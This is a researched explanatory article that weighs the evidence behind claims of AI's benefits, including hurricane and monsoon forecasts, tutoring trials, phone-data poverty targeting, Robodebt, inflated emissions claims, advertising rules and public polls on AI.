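In the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline's three-day position forecasts were off by an average of 544 km and the official ones by 151 km, which gives the official forecasts a skill of 72%.

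Few claims about AI are tested this well. Forecasters issue their predictions before the outcome is known, and the centre compares rival forecasts only on storms and times that all of them covered. Although the centre judges its own forecasts, its review of 2025 ranks a competitor ahead of it on several measures.

### DeepMind against the official forecast

That competitor is a hurricane model from Google DeepMind. Traditional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere on some of the world's most expensive supercomputers. DeepMind's model instead learned from past global weather and 45 years of storm records, and it produces forecasts much faster, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). These were the average errors in 2025, converted from nautical miles and knots:

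| | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Path, Atlantic:** official | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km |
| DeepMind | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km |
| **Path, eastern Pacific:** official | 51 km | 97 km | 207 km |
| DeepMind | 51 km | 84 km | 162 km |
| **Strength, Atlantic:** official | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 38 km/h |
| DeepMind | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 41 km/h |
| **Strength, eastern Pacific:** official | 15 km/h | 19 km/h | 26 km/h |
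| DeepMind | 16 km/h | 24 km/h | 31 km/h |

DeepMind's forecasts of where storms would go were mostly more accurate than the official ones, but they were only equally accurate one day ahead in the eastern Pacific and slightly less accurate five days ahead in the Atlantic. The official forecasts of storm strength were as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. Small differences in the table mean little, because the five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors.

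The model's lead in predicting storm paths grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September, its five-day path errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It was still about as accurate as the official forecast on storm strength, and a method that blends several models did better than either. These figures cover only part of the season.

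Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The Atlantic results for 2025 support this, since its three-day error was almost the same as the two-day error of Europe's leading physics-based model (121 km). The gain over the official forecast was smaller, because forecasters already combine many models with their own judgement. The official forecast's average error reached 123 km a little over two and a half days ahead, so DeepMind's advantage at that range was about nine hours.

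The comparison may understate what AI contributed, because the official forecasters could see AI forecasts too. The centre first used them in its daily work in 2025, and that year its path forecasts for the eastern Pacific set accuracy records from one to five days ahead. The storms there were easier to forecast than usual, but skill at three days also rose, from an average of 68.5% over the previous five years to 75.6%. AI may have contributed to this, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

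Other AI models have been less reliable. The European weather centre's model predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but was worse at predicting their strength than a simple calculation from past storms. Its developers have since found a correction that cut the errors in strength by two-thirds in tests on that season's storms.

### What do people do with a better storm forecast?

A more accurate forecast helps only if somebody acts on it. The hurricane centre issues a warning about 36 hours before dangerous winds are expected to reach a coast. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's path error at 36 hours was 64 km, compared with 78 km for the official forecast. That 14 km difference matters to towns at the edge of the danger zone, but it wouldn't change the decision to evacuate in most places. Larger gains at four or five days could be more useful to governments, which need time to move supplies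 and open shelters.

People who organise evacuations also want a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecast had the smallest average error, but its predicted path kept shifting back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. Local 10 reported that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. So there is still a good case for having a person decide what to tell the public.

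Google DeepMind also says its model helped the centre forecast Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Four days before landfall, the official forecast of Melissa's position was wrong by only 11 nautical miles (20 km), according to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency. Over the whole storm, DeepMind's path forecasts were as good as or slightly better than the official ones. The company's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody can tell how many more people would have died if the centre had made its forecast without AI.

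The best evidence on whether better forecasts reduce people's losses predates AI forecasting. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) studied major US hurricanes since 2005 and found that damage was greater where forecasters had underestimated the wind. It estimated that improvements in forecasting since 2007 had cut the total cost of a hurricane by 19%, or about $5 billion on average. AI could bring similar savings if it predicts the wind in each place more accurately, which requires predicting both a storm's path and its strength. So far, AI has mainly improved predictions of the path.

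### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers have to decide what and how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million of them forecasts of when the rains would start, up to four weeks ahead. Researchers had tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoons, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. They then combined the best two, Google's NeuralGCM and the European centre's AI model, with more than 100 years of Indian rainfall records.

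That year the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for almost three weeks. The AI forecast had predicted the pause. The prediction was useful, but one season isn't enough to tell how often such forecasts are right.

The economist and Nobel laureate Michael Kremer, who co-directs the initiative behind the forecasts, said they were likely generating more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government spent. Such a high ratio is possible because text messages are so cheap. If reaching a farmer cost 10 cents, an average benefit of $10 per farmer would amount to $100 per dollar spent. But when Kremer said this, researchers had not yet surveyed the farmers to find out how many had read the messages or changed their plans, so the estimate rested on other evidence.

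*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant evidence, a randomised trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. Some villages received a forecast about 40 days before the rains, some were offered insurance, and the rest received neither. The forecast predicted an average monsoon. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain, which allows a longer growing season, and good news for those who had expected late rain.

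The forecast moved farmers' expectations of when the rain would come 26% closer to the actual date. Farmers planted less land after bad news and more after good news. Across all the villages with the forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the comparison group, although this result was barely statistically significant. Farming profits did not clearly rise, perhaps partly because floods hit many of the villages in July.

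However, the forecast in this trial didn't come from AI. Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research made it with a 2016 method that predicts the monsoon's start from air temperature and humidity in particular regions. The trial is decent evidence that an accurate early forecast helps farmers. That evidence applies to the 2025 text messages only if the AI forecasts are as accurate and farmers trust a text as much as a forecast delivered with the help of a respected agricultural research institute.

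The World Bank seems to have missed this distinction in its *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The report credits "an AI weather forecasting system" in Telangana with net savings of as much as $560 per farmer, according to Telangana Today's *AI-powered weather forecasts help small farmers in Telangana save USD 560 each* (2026). The figures match those from the trial of the Potsdam forecast. In an earlier summary of that trial, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), the $560 applies only to the third of farmers who got bad news, not to every farmer as the newspaper's headline implies. These farmers' crop sales and farm profits fell, but they borrowed less and more of them ran other businesses. Farmers who got good news saved $238 more than their comparison group, and the remaining third saved no more than theirs. The later paper describes the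 overall estimate for savings as imprecise.

Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. In Colombia, farmers who received weather forecasts and crop prices by text spent about $103 less on labour, but that estimate is also imprecise, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). Similar messages in the Indian state of Maharashtra didn't change what farmers did.

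A direct test of AI forecasts may be coming. Mukherjee (2026) reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026. The model forecasts up to four weeks ahead in 16 states. According to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*, Telangana plans to send its farmers advice based on the forecasts as text, voice notes and images, and the project has a research partner to evaluate it. If villages chosen at random get the messages later than others, researchers could find out whether the AI forecasts raise farmers' incomes.

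### Do pupils learn more with AI?

In teaching, researchers have tested AI itself in randomised trials. They often report the effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. An improvement of 0.23 standard deviations, for example, would move a pupil from 50th place in a group of 100 to about 41st.

| Trial | Help from AI | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
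| Nigeria | GPT-4 in after-school sessions with a teacher | No after-school sessions | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
| United States | GPT-4 advising human tutors | Human tutors alone | 66% of pupils mastered a topic, against 62% |
| Britain | Google's LearnLM, with a human tutor checking each message | Human tutors alone | 66.2% solved a problem on the next topic, against 60.7% |
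| Turkey | GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | Textbook and notes | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Turkey | GPT-4 set up to give hints | Textbook and notes | No significant difference in exam scores |

The Nigerian result has attracted the most attention. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in the World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot while teachers guided them. The World Bank equated the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That conversion uses the gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, and the comparison group had no sessions on these. The conversion also implies that pupils normally gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year, so the estimate depends as much on how little they learn in school as on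 the programme's effect.

The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial shows that six weeks of extra English with a teacher and a chatbot works well. That is useful to a government deciding whether to pay for such a programme, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot added. Measuring that would require a third group that attended the same sessions with a teacher and ordinary exercises.

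The American trial isolates the AI's contribution better, because pupils in both groups had human tutors. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. The tool suggests hints and questions that a tutor can edit before sending them to a pupil. Mastery, measured by a short quiz at the end of a lesson, rose by only four percentage points on average, but by nine among pupils whose tutors had poor ratings. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, so even a small benefit could justify the expense. The quiz doesn't show how much pupils remembered months later.

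The British trial took place in 2025 on Eedi, an online platform for learning mathematics. LearnLM drafted the messages to pupils, and the supervising tutors sent 76% of them with no more than one or two characters changed. The trial had only 165 pupils in five schools, so a lead of 5.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The more convincing finding is that experienced tutors were willing to send most of the AI's drafts, which could let one tutor help more pupils. However, the trial didn't test how pupils do when nobody checks the messages.

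### Why one chatbot lowered exam scores

The Turkish experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned high school classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version of the same model or with only their books. Pupils then took an exam without any help.

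The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%. Many had asked it for the answers. These pupils didn't think they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the harm.

The tutoring version had the correct solution to each problem, hints written by teachers, and instructions not to give the answer away. Pupils who used it scored 127% higher in practice than those with only books. This design prevented the harm, but it did not improve pupils' exam scores.

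Withholding answers is probably the main reason some chatbots help students learn. In the American trial, tutors with the AI asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away the answer. But the two Turkish versions also differed in accuracy, because GPT-4 got the problems wrong about half the time without the teachers' solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces one source of harm but also makes copying their answers more tempting.

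Supervision also matters. Nigerian pupils used a general-purpose chatbot and still learned more, perhaps because teachers gave them tasks and prompts that made them practise. They also had extra lessons, whereas the Turkish pupils used the chatbot when they would otherwise have worked through problems themselves. Giving a child a chatbot for homework is closer to the Turkish case.

A newer trial suggests that AI can also help by setting exercises at a suitable difficulty and leaving students to solve them. In a 2026 working paper, Chung, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also ran the Turkish experiment, report on about 770 Taiwanese high school students who took a programming course. All the students had the same AI tutor. For half of them, software also chose each next exercise based on how the student was doing, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. The students with personalised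 exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam.

The World Bank now says that AI tutoring has meaningfully improved learning in several countries. The trials support this claim for supervised programmes and carefully designed tools, but they don't support the broader claim that pupils learn more when they have access to a chatbot.

### Using phone records to find the poorest people

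When Covid-19 struck in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send money to its poorest citizens but had no up-to-date list of them. Officials worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly on a substitute. The researchers surveyed thousands of people about their living standards and trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns in their phone records, such as how often they called and how much data they used. The programme then used the model to rank other subscribers in the country's poorest districts and sent money to the phones of those ranked poorest.

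Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) measured how often this method missed people who should have qualified. The phone method made 4 to 21% fewer of these *exclusion errors* than the government's other realistic options, which were based on where people lived. But it made 9 to 35% more than methods that would have required a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. It still missed roughly half of the poorest people in the areas it covered.

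The method was therefore a reasonable choice in an emergency, when the alternative was to pick people by district. It would not justify a country giving up a good register. It also misses people without a phone, who may be among the poorest.

A separate randomised trial of the payments in Togo found that people who received them had better food security and mental health. That benefit came from the payments themselves, and the model helped by directing somewhat more of the money to the people who needed it most.

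Results from other countries are also a reason for caution. The World Bank calls algorithms based on phone data "not yet a solution" for identifying poor people, because of their shortcomings in Bangladesh. A study there by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues found that household surveys identified the poor more accurately than phone data did, but that phone data could be more cost-effective for a national programme because surveying every household is expensive. A government could use the money it saves on surveys to pay more people, so the less accurate method may sometimes help more of the poor.

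### Australia's automated debts

Automation can also take money away from people. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a system that became known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, it spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the fortnightly average.

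Suppose a woman was out of work and claimed benefits from July to December, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. Her income for the year was A$26,000. The system would average that over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those for which she had reported no income. She would then receive a demand to repay some of her benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

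Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without a change in the law. The government went ahead and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people before it abandoned the method. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The government had expected to save billions, but by the commission's account the scheme cost over A$500 million more than it brought in.

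Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, so it isn't evidence that AI models make bad predictions. Until the system was automated, staff usually checked discrepancies with the employer before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the people accused had to find payslips from years earlier or repay money they didn't owe. A more accurate model would have led to fewer false accusations, but anyone accused would still have had to disprove the debt themselves.

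## How do benefit claims outgrow their evidence?

Most inflated claims about AI are not as wrong as the forecast that Robodebt would save billions. There is usually a real study behind them, and somebody has made it sound as though it found more than it did. A few kinds of change account for most of the cases so far:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Simulated cases stand in for practice | Microsoft announced scores on simulated patients as *Building Medical Superintelligence* |
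| An estimate loses its confidence interval | MASAI's press release gave "12%" without the range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more |
| A process measure becomes an outcome | Britain's health department presented minutes saved on emails as more time for patients |
| Volunteers stand in for a whole country | 86 hand-picked case studies became a forecast for the NHS |
| Predictive AI's results support generative AI | Google's 41 million tonnes of avoided emissions owe nothing to chatbots |
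| Costs and harms drop out | Nabla's press release left out the mistakes in its scribe's notes |
| Favourable studies appear first | AI Consult's lower error rates made news a year before the trial that found no clear benefit to patients |

Benefit claims can outgrow their evidence without anyone lying. A press officer may shorten a sentence, and a journalist working from the press release can't tell what was cut. Researchers can also count errors in clinical notes sooner than they can find out whether patients recovered, so early news about a tool will tend to be better than later news, even if everyone reports it accurately.

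### How a consultancy's experience became "research"

The claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030 went through several of these changes. It began with *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI* (Degot, Duranton and colleagues, 2021), an article by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells AI projects to companies. The article says that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10%, but not how many clients this covers or how the reductions were measured. It adds that if companies and governments applied AI to all emissions, the reduction would be 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year, which is simply 5 to 10% of the world total of 53 billion.

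Both clients described in the article fell short of the range. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, and an oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5%. BCG argued that the steelmaker was already unusually efficient and that the rest of the industry could manage 5 to 10%, which may be true. The oil company's saving was only 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year, which implies total emissions of about 350,000 tonnes. That is far too little for a major oil company, so the percentage presumably covers a small part of its operations.

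Even if the average BCG client did save 5 to 10%, that would be a poor basis for estimating savings worldwide. Degot and colleagues themselves wrote that large companies are especially well placed to benefit because they have so much data. Much of the world's greenhouse gas comes from cattle, cleared forests and home boilers, and we can learn very little about those from a steelworks full of sensors.

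In 2022 BCG still described the figure as a cut in one organisation's footprint, which would reach billions of tonnes "if scaled globally". The next version appeared in the November 2023 report that Matias and Brandt announced, which BCG says Google commissioned and co-wrote. The report called the article "a 2021 BCG study" and added a deadline of 2030 to the estimate. Its definition of AI also included "advanced analytics", which covers a good deal of ordinary statistics.

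A month later, an opinion piece by Brandt and BCG's Rich Lesser in Fortune (2023) introduced the figure with the words "Research shows". Google used it again in its 2024 environmental report, this time after "In fact", according to The Independent's *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals*. Google's report also disclosed that the company's emissions had risen by 48% since 2019. The wording had grown more confident over three years, but the evidence for the figure was still BCG's experience with its clients.

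Google and BCG's 2023 report did describe the figure as a potential that would require all organisations to embrace AI fully. It also cited two other estimates. Microsoft and the accountancy firm PwC estimated that using AI in four sectors could cut global emissions by 4%, and executives in a survey guessed that AI would cut emissions by 15.9% within three to five years. The first estimate comes from a model co-produced by a company that sells AI and the second is a collection of opinions, so neither does much to confirm BCG's figure.

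### An audit of 154 climate claims

Ketan Joshi, who traced the figure to BCG's article, then examined other claims of this kind. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, collected 154 written statements that some use of AI reduces emissions. They came from eight prominent sources that Joshi found by searching online: two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, one academic article, four Microsoft documents and Google's 2025 environmental report. Joshi recorded what type of AI each statement was about and the strongest evidence it cited:

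| Strongest evidence cited | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Published academic paper | 26% |
| Company report or website | 29% |
| News media, campaign groups, public institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some of the references were very weak. The IEA wrote that AI tools could prevent up to 50% of building material waste, and cited the website of a company that estimates construction costs, where Joshi found no primary evidence. For a claim that a cruise line had cut its fuel use by 5%, the IEA cited a maritime website that names no human authors.

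The audit needs the same scrutiny. Environmental campaign groups commissioned it, and their press release, *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (Beyond Fossil Fuels, 2026), called 74% of the claims "unproven". That figure counts every claim that didn't cite a published academic paper. Joshi graded each claim by the kind of source it cited, and didn't check whether the source supported the claim or whether the claim was true. Falling gas bills published on a factory's own website would count as weak evidence, while an academic paper about a simulated factory would count as strong.

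Calling the claims a "hoax" goes even further beyond the evidence. Joshi wrote that the results don't suggest AI will have no climate benefits, and that some of the statements rest on measured reductions. The audit also left out the mathematical models behind the largest claims, so it can't show that those models are wrong. Half of the eight sources came from Microsoft, so the percentages describe these documents better than they describe the industry.

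More importantly, only four of the 154 statements concerned general-purpose chatbots, all of them in a 2023 Microsoft document. Joshi put the other 150 under "traditional" AI, including 17 statements about AI of unclear type and some about specialised generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. Stricter definitions would lower the 150 somewhat but would hardly change the conclusion. Joshi also cites forecasts by Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as other AI in 2030. Chatbots may still help the climate in ways that are hard to trace, for example by helping an engineer design a better battery.

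### Could AI still be good for the climate?

The companies' best argument is that the savings are much larger than the emissions. The 41 million tonnes of savings Google claims is roughly three times its own emissions, according to its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that those emissions reached a record in 2025, as did Google's use of electricity and water.

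How much Google's products reduce emissions depends on what would have happened without them. Google's 2025 report said Solar API, a tool that maps rooftops for solar panels, helped partners cut 6 million tonnes of emissions in the previous year. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the total saving from solar installations planned with the tool's help, including any that people would have built anyway. If the tool was the reason for one installation in ten, it saved 0.6 million tonnes. That would still be 600 times the emissions from running it, so the tool could be well worth having even if Google's figure was too high. Google also counts Solar API among the nine products behind the 41 million tonnes.

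The most careful case is IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), which estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. That is close to the bottom of Google's range, though it is for five years later and covers only energy. PC Gamer put the cut at 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A later IEA update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected that data centres would emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035. On these figures, achieving only a quarter of the possible savings would cancel out the data centres' emissions.

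So a net benefit is plausible, but the savings are less certain than the growth in data centres. Companies are already paying for the data centres, while the savings depend on factories, grid operators and landlords who often lack the data or skills to use AI. The IEA warned that there was "currently no momentum" that could ensure wide adoption. According to its 2026 update, AI could save 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035 if those barriers fall, but economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%. AI might therefore slightly lower or slightly raise the world's energy use, and the effect on emissions would depend on where the energy came from. In 2025 the IEA judged that fears of AI accelerating climate change and hopes of AI alone solving it both appeared overstated, which still seems right.

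### Press releases and sponsors

Researchers have studied exaggeration most closely in health news. A 2014 *BMJ* study by Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and the news stories that followed. A third of the press releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. Of the news stories that followed those releases, 81% exaggerated too, compared with 18% of the stories that followed accurate ones.

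The study can't prove that press releases caused the difference, since some findings may tempt everyone to exaggerate. But it suggests that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists begins with the researchers' own institutions. There was also little sign that exaggerating won more coverage. The same research group later ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases, editing the headlines and main claims of some to match the evidence. About 55% got into the news with or without this editing, so press officers seem to lose little by being accurate.

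Some exaggeration starts in the papers themselves. In a 2012 study in *PLOS Medicine*, Yavchitz and colleagues looked at reports of 70 randomised trials for "spin", wording that made a treatment look more beneficial than the results showed. They found it in 40% of the papers' abstracts and 47% of the press releases, and a press release was more than five times as likely to contain spin if the abstract did. AI papers have similar problems. In a 2023 review of 152 studies of medical prediction models built with machine learning, Andaur Navarro and colleagues found 21 abstracts that recommended using the model in daily practice. For 20 of the 21, nobody had tested the model on patients from anywhere other than where it was developed.

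Who pays for a study matters as well. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that studies of drugs and medical devices were 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. The usual checks for bias didn't explain the gap. Sponsors may choose easier comparisons or leave disappointing studies unpublished.

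There is less research on AI in particular, but companies supply much of the evidence about their own products. Van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in *European Radiology* in 2021 that 64 of 100 AI products for reading medical images had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked. They found 237 papers on the other 36, and the seller had helped to fund or write about half of them. The sepsis model scored 0.63 when independent researchers tested it, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported.

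A company's study can still have value. The first study of AI Consult, which OpenAI paid for, and the Copilot experiment by Microsoft's researchers both reported disappointing results along with good ones. When a company sponsors a study, readers have reason to check whether the study's plan was registered in advance and whether anyone else has repeated the study.

Unpublished failures are harder to detect. In a 2024 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Han and colleagues found that 81% of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice reported success on their primary outcome. Some of that success is real, and much of it reflects easy targets, such as spotting more growths during a colonoscopy. But a rate that high also suggests that some unsuccessful trials were never published.

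### What advertisers have to prove

Advertising law offers a partial remedy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Britain's advertising code requires them to hold documentary evidence. A regulator can therefore act against an unsupported claim without proving that it is false.

American regulators have applied this rule to AI several times:

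- DoNotPay sold what it called a "robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000.
- Workado advertised a tool that was supposedly 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. In 2025 the FTC said that independent tests had put its accuracy on general text at 53%, and that its developers had trained it mainly on academic writing.
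- Pieces Technologies told Texas hospitals that its software for summarising patients' records made severe errors less than once in 100,000 times. The state's attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2024 to disclose how it calculates such figures.

The National Advertising Division, through which American advertisers regulate themselves, made the ruling most relevant to governments' claims of time savings. Microsoft had claimed that Copilot makes users more productive, citing a survey in which 67 to 75% of users said it did. In 2025 the division found that the survey showed only that users felt more productive. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis, and Microsoft agreed to comply. By that standard, the NHS's figure of 43 minutes saved would need a prominent label saying that it is based on users'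 own estimates.

In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority can have a misleading advertisement withdrawn but can't fine anyone. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law. In 2022 the Advertising Standards Authority banned two HSBC posters about the bank's green investments because they left out its financing of companies with high emissions. A technology company that advertised the emissions its AI had saved without mentioning its own record-high emissions could face the same objection.

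These rules rarely apply to the largest promises. Nobody can hold documentary evidence that AI will cure most diseases by 2036, and an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not usually deceptive. Amodei's forecast to investors falls mainly under securities law. American law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits if they carry proper warnings, but not forecasts made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. Even then, an investor who sued would probably have to show that Amodei didn't believe the forecast or misled investors by leaving out facts. Regulators can act much more easily on statements about the present. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they didn't.

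Government announcements mostly escape too. Britain's advertising code covers the government's paid advertisements but not its press releases, where the 43-minute figure appeared. The Office for Statistics Regulation can publicly criticise a minister's use of figures, but it can't punish anyone. In practice, journalists checked that figure.

### When sceptics exaggerate

Critics make the same kinds of mistakes in the other direction. Global Warming Is Real misreported Joshi's figure of 26% of statements as 26% of technology companies. The most common error is to treat weak evidence of a benefit as evidence of no benefit. It would be a mistake to read AI Consult's trial that way, for example.

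The widely repeated sceptical statistic that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of public announcements. *The GenAI Divide* reported that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. The remaining 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that did run one succeeded, which would be unremarkable for new software. The report also counted a tool as successful only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profits, so a tool that modestly helped staff or customers would have counted as a failure.

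Old results cause problems too, because AI changes faster than the literature. In 2021 Freeman and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that 34 of 36 AI systems for reading mammograms were less accurate than a single radiologist. This was a fair warning then, but anyone who quotes it now should also mention MASAI, in which radiologists working with a newer program found more cancers. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down became outdated even faster.

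Estimates of AI's harms go out of date in the same way. A widely quoted estimate from 2023 was that one ChatGPT request used about 3 watt-hours of electricity. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, and the IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The old figure is therefore probably about ten times too high for a simple question. But the IEA reports that making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so the old figure may now be far too low for what many people do with AI.

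## Why is the public sceptical?

Companies and governments have promoted AI's benefits for years, but many people remain wary, especially in the United States. From 22 to 28 June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited.

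Public concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, to 52% by the following summer, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew Research Center (2026) used the same question wording throughout. But since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other American pollsters asked different questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a yearly survey with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a telephone poll. NBC News (2026) asked voters to rate their feelings about people, groups and other subjects from very positive to very negative. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

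| Poll | When and whom (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June, 3,488 adults | More excited or more concerned? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
| Bentley-Gallup | Adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% harm, 9% good, 52% equal amounts |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March, 1,000 registered voters | Feelings about AI | 46% negative, 26% positive |
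| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Fortune (2026) reported that only the Democratic Party and Iran scored worse than AI among the subjects in an NBC poll. Voters in the poll also thought, by 57% to 34%, that AI's costs outweigh its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026).

Poll results depend heavily on the answer options. Only 9% of Gallup's respondents thought AI did more good than harm, but they could also choose "equal amounts". Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% chose "more good", though its question was about people's own lives. Still, quoting the 9% figures from Pew or Gallup as the share of Americans who see good in AI leaves out a large group with mixed feelings.

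### Other countries are more hopeful

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a March–April 2025 survey by the polling firm Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Of these, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. But 52% said such products made them nervous.

People in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore are among the most excited about AI and expect it to improve the job market, while North Americans and Europeans tend to be less excited and more nervous. In Singapore, 81% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country in the survey. Since Singaporeans and Americans can use mostly the same chatbots, the technology alone can't explain the gap.

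Some of the contrast with Pew comes from Ipsos's method. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the phrase "products and services" brings useful things to mind. Ipsos also surveys people online, so its samples in poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the population.

Europeans' answers show how the same people can be hopeful and worried. In a survey for the European Commission, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life over the next 20 years, but 66% thought it would destroy more jobs than it creates, according to Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*

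### What do people doubt?

Few people doubt that AI is useful for something. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that they hurt it. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so about six in ten users felt more productive, though they may be wrong, as METR's programmers were. People also have high hopes for AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026) in late 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else.

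People are more sceptical of what companies say. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study by the media-analysis firm CARMA, reports that nearly six in ten people across 19 countries thought companies exaggerated their use of AI.

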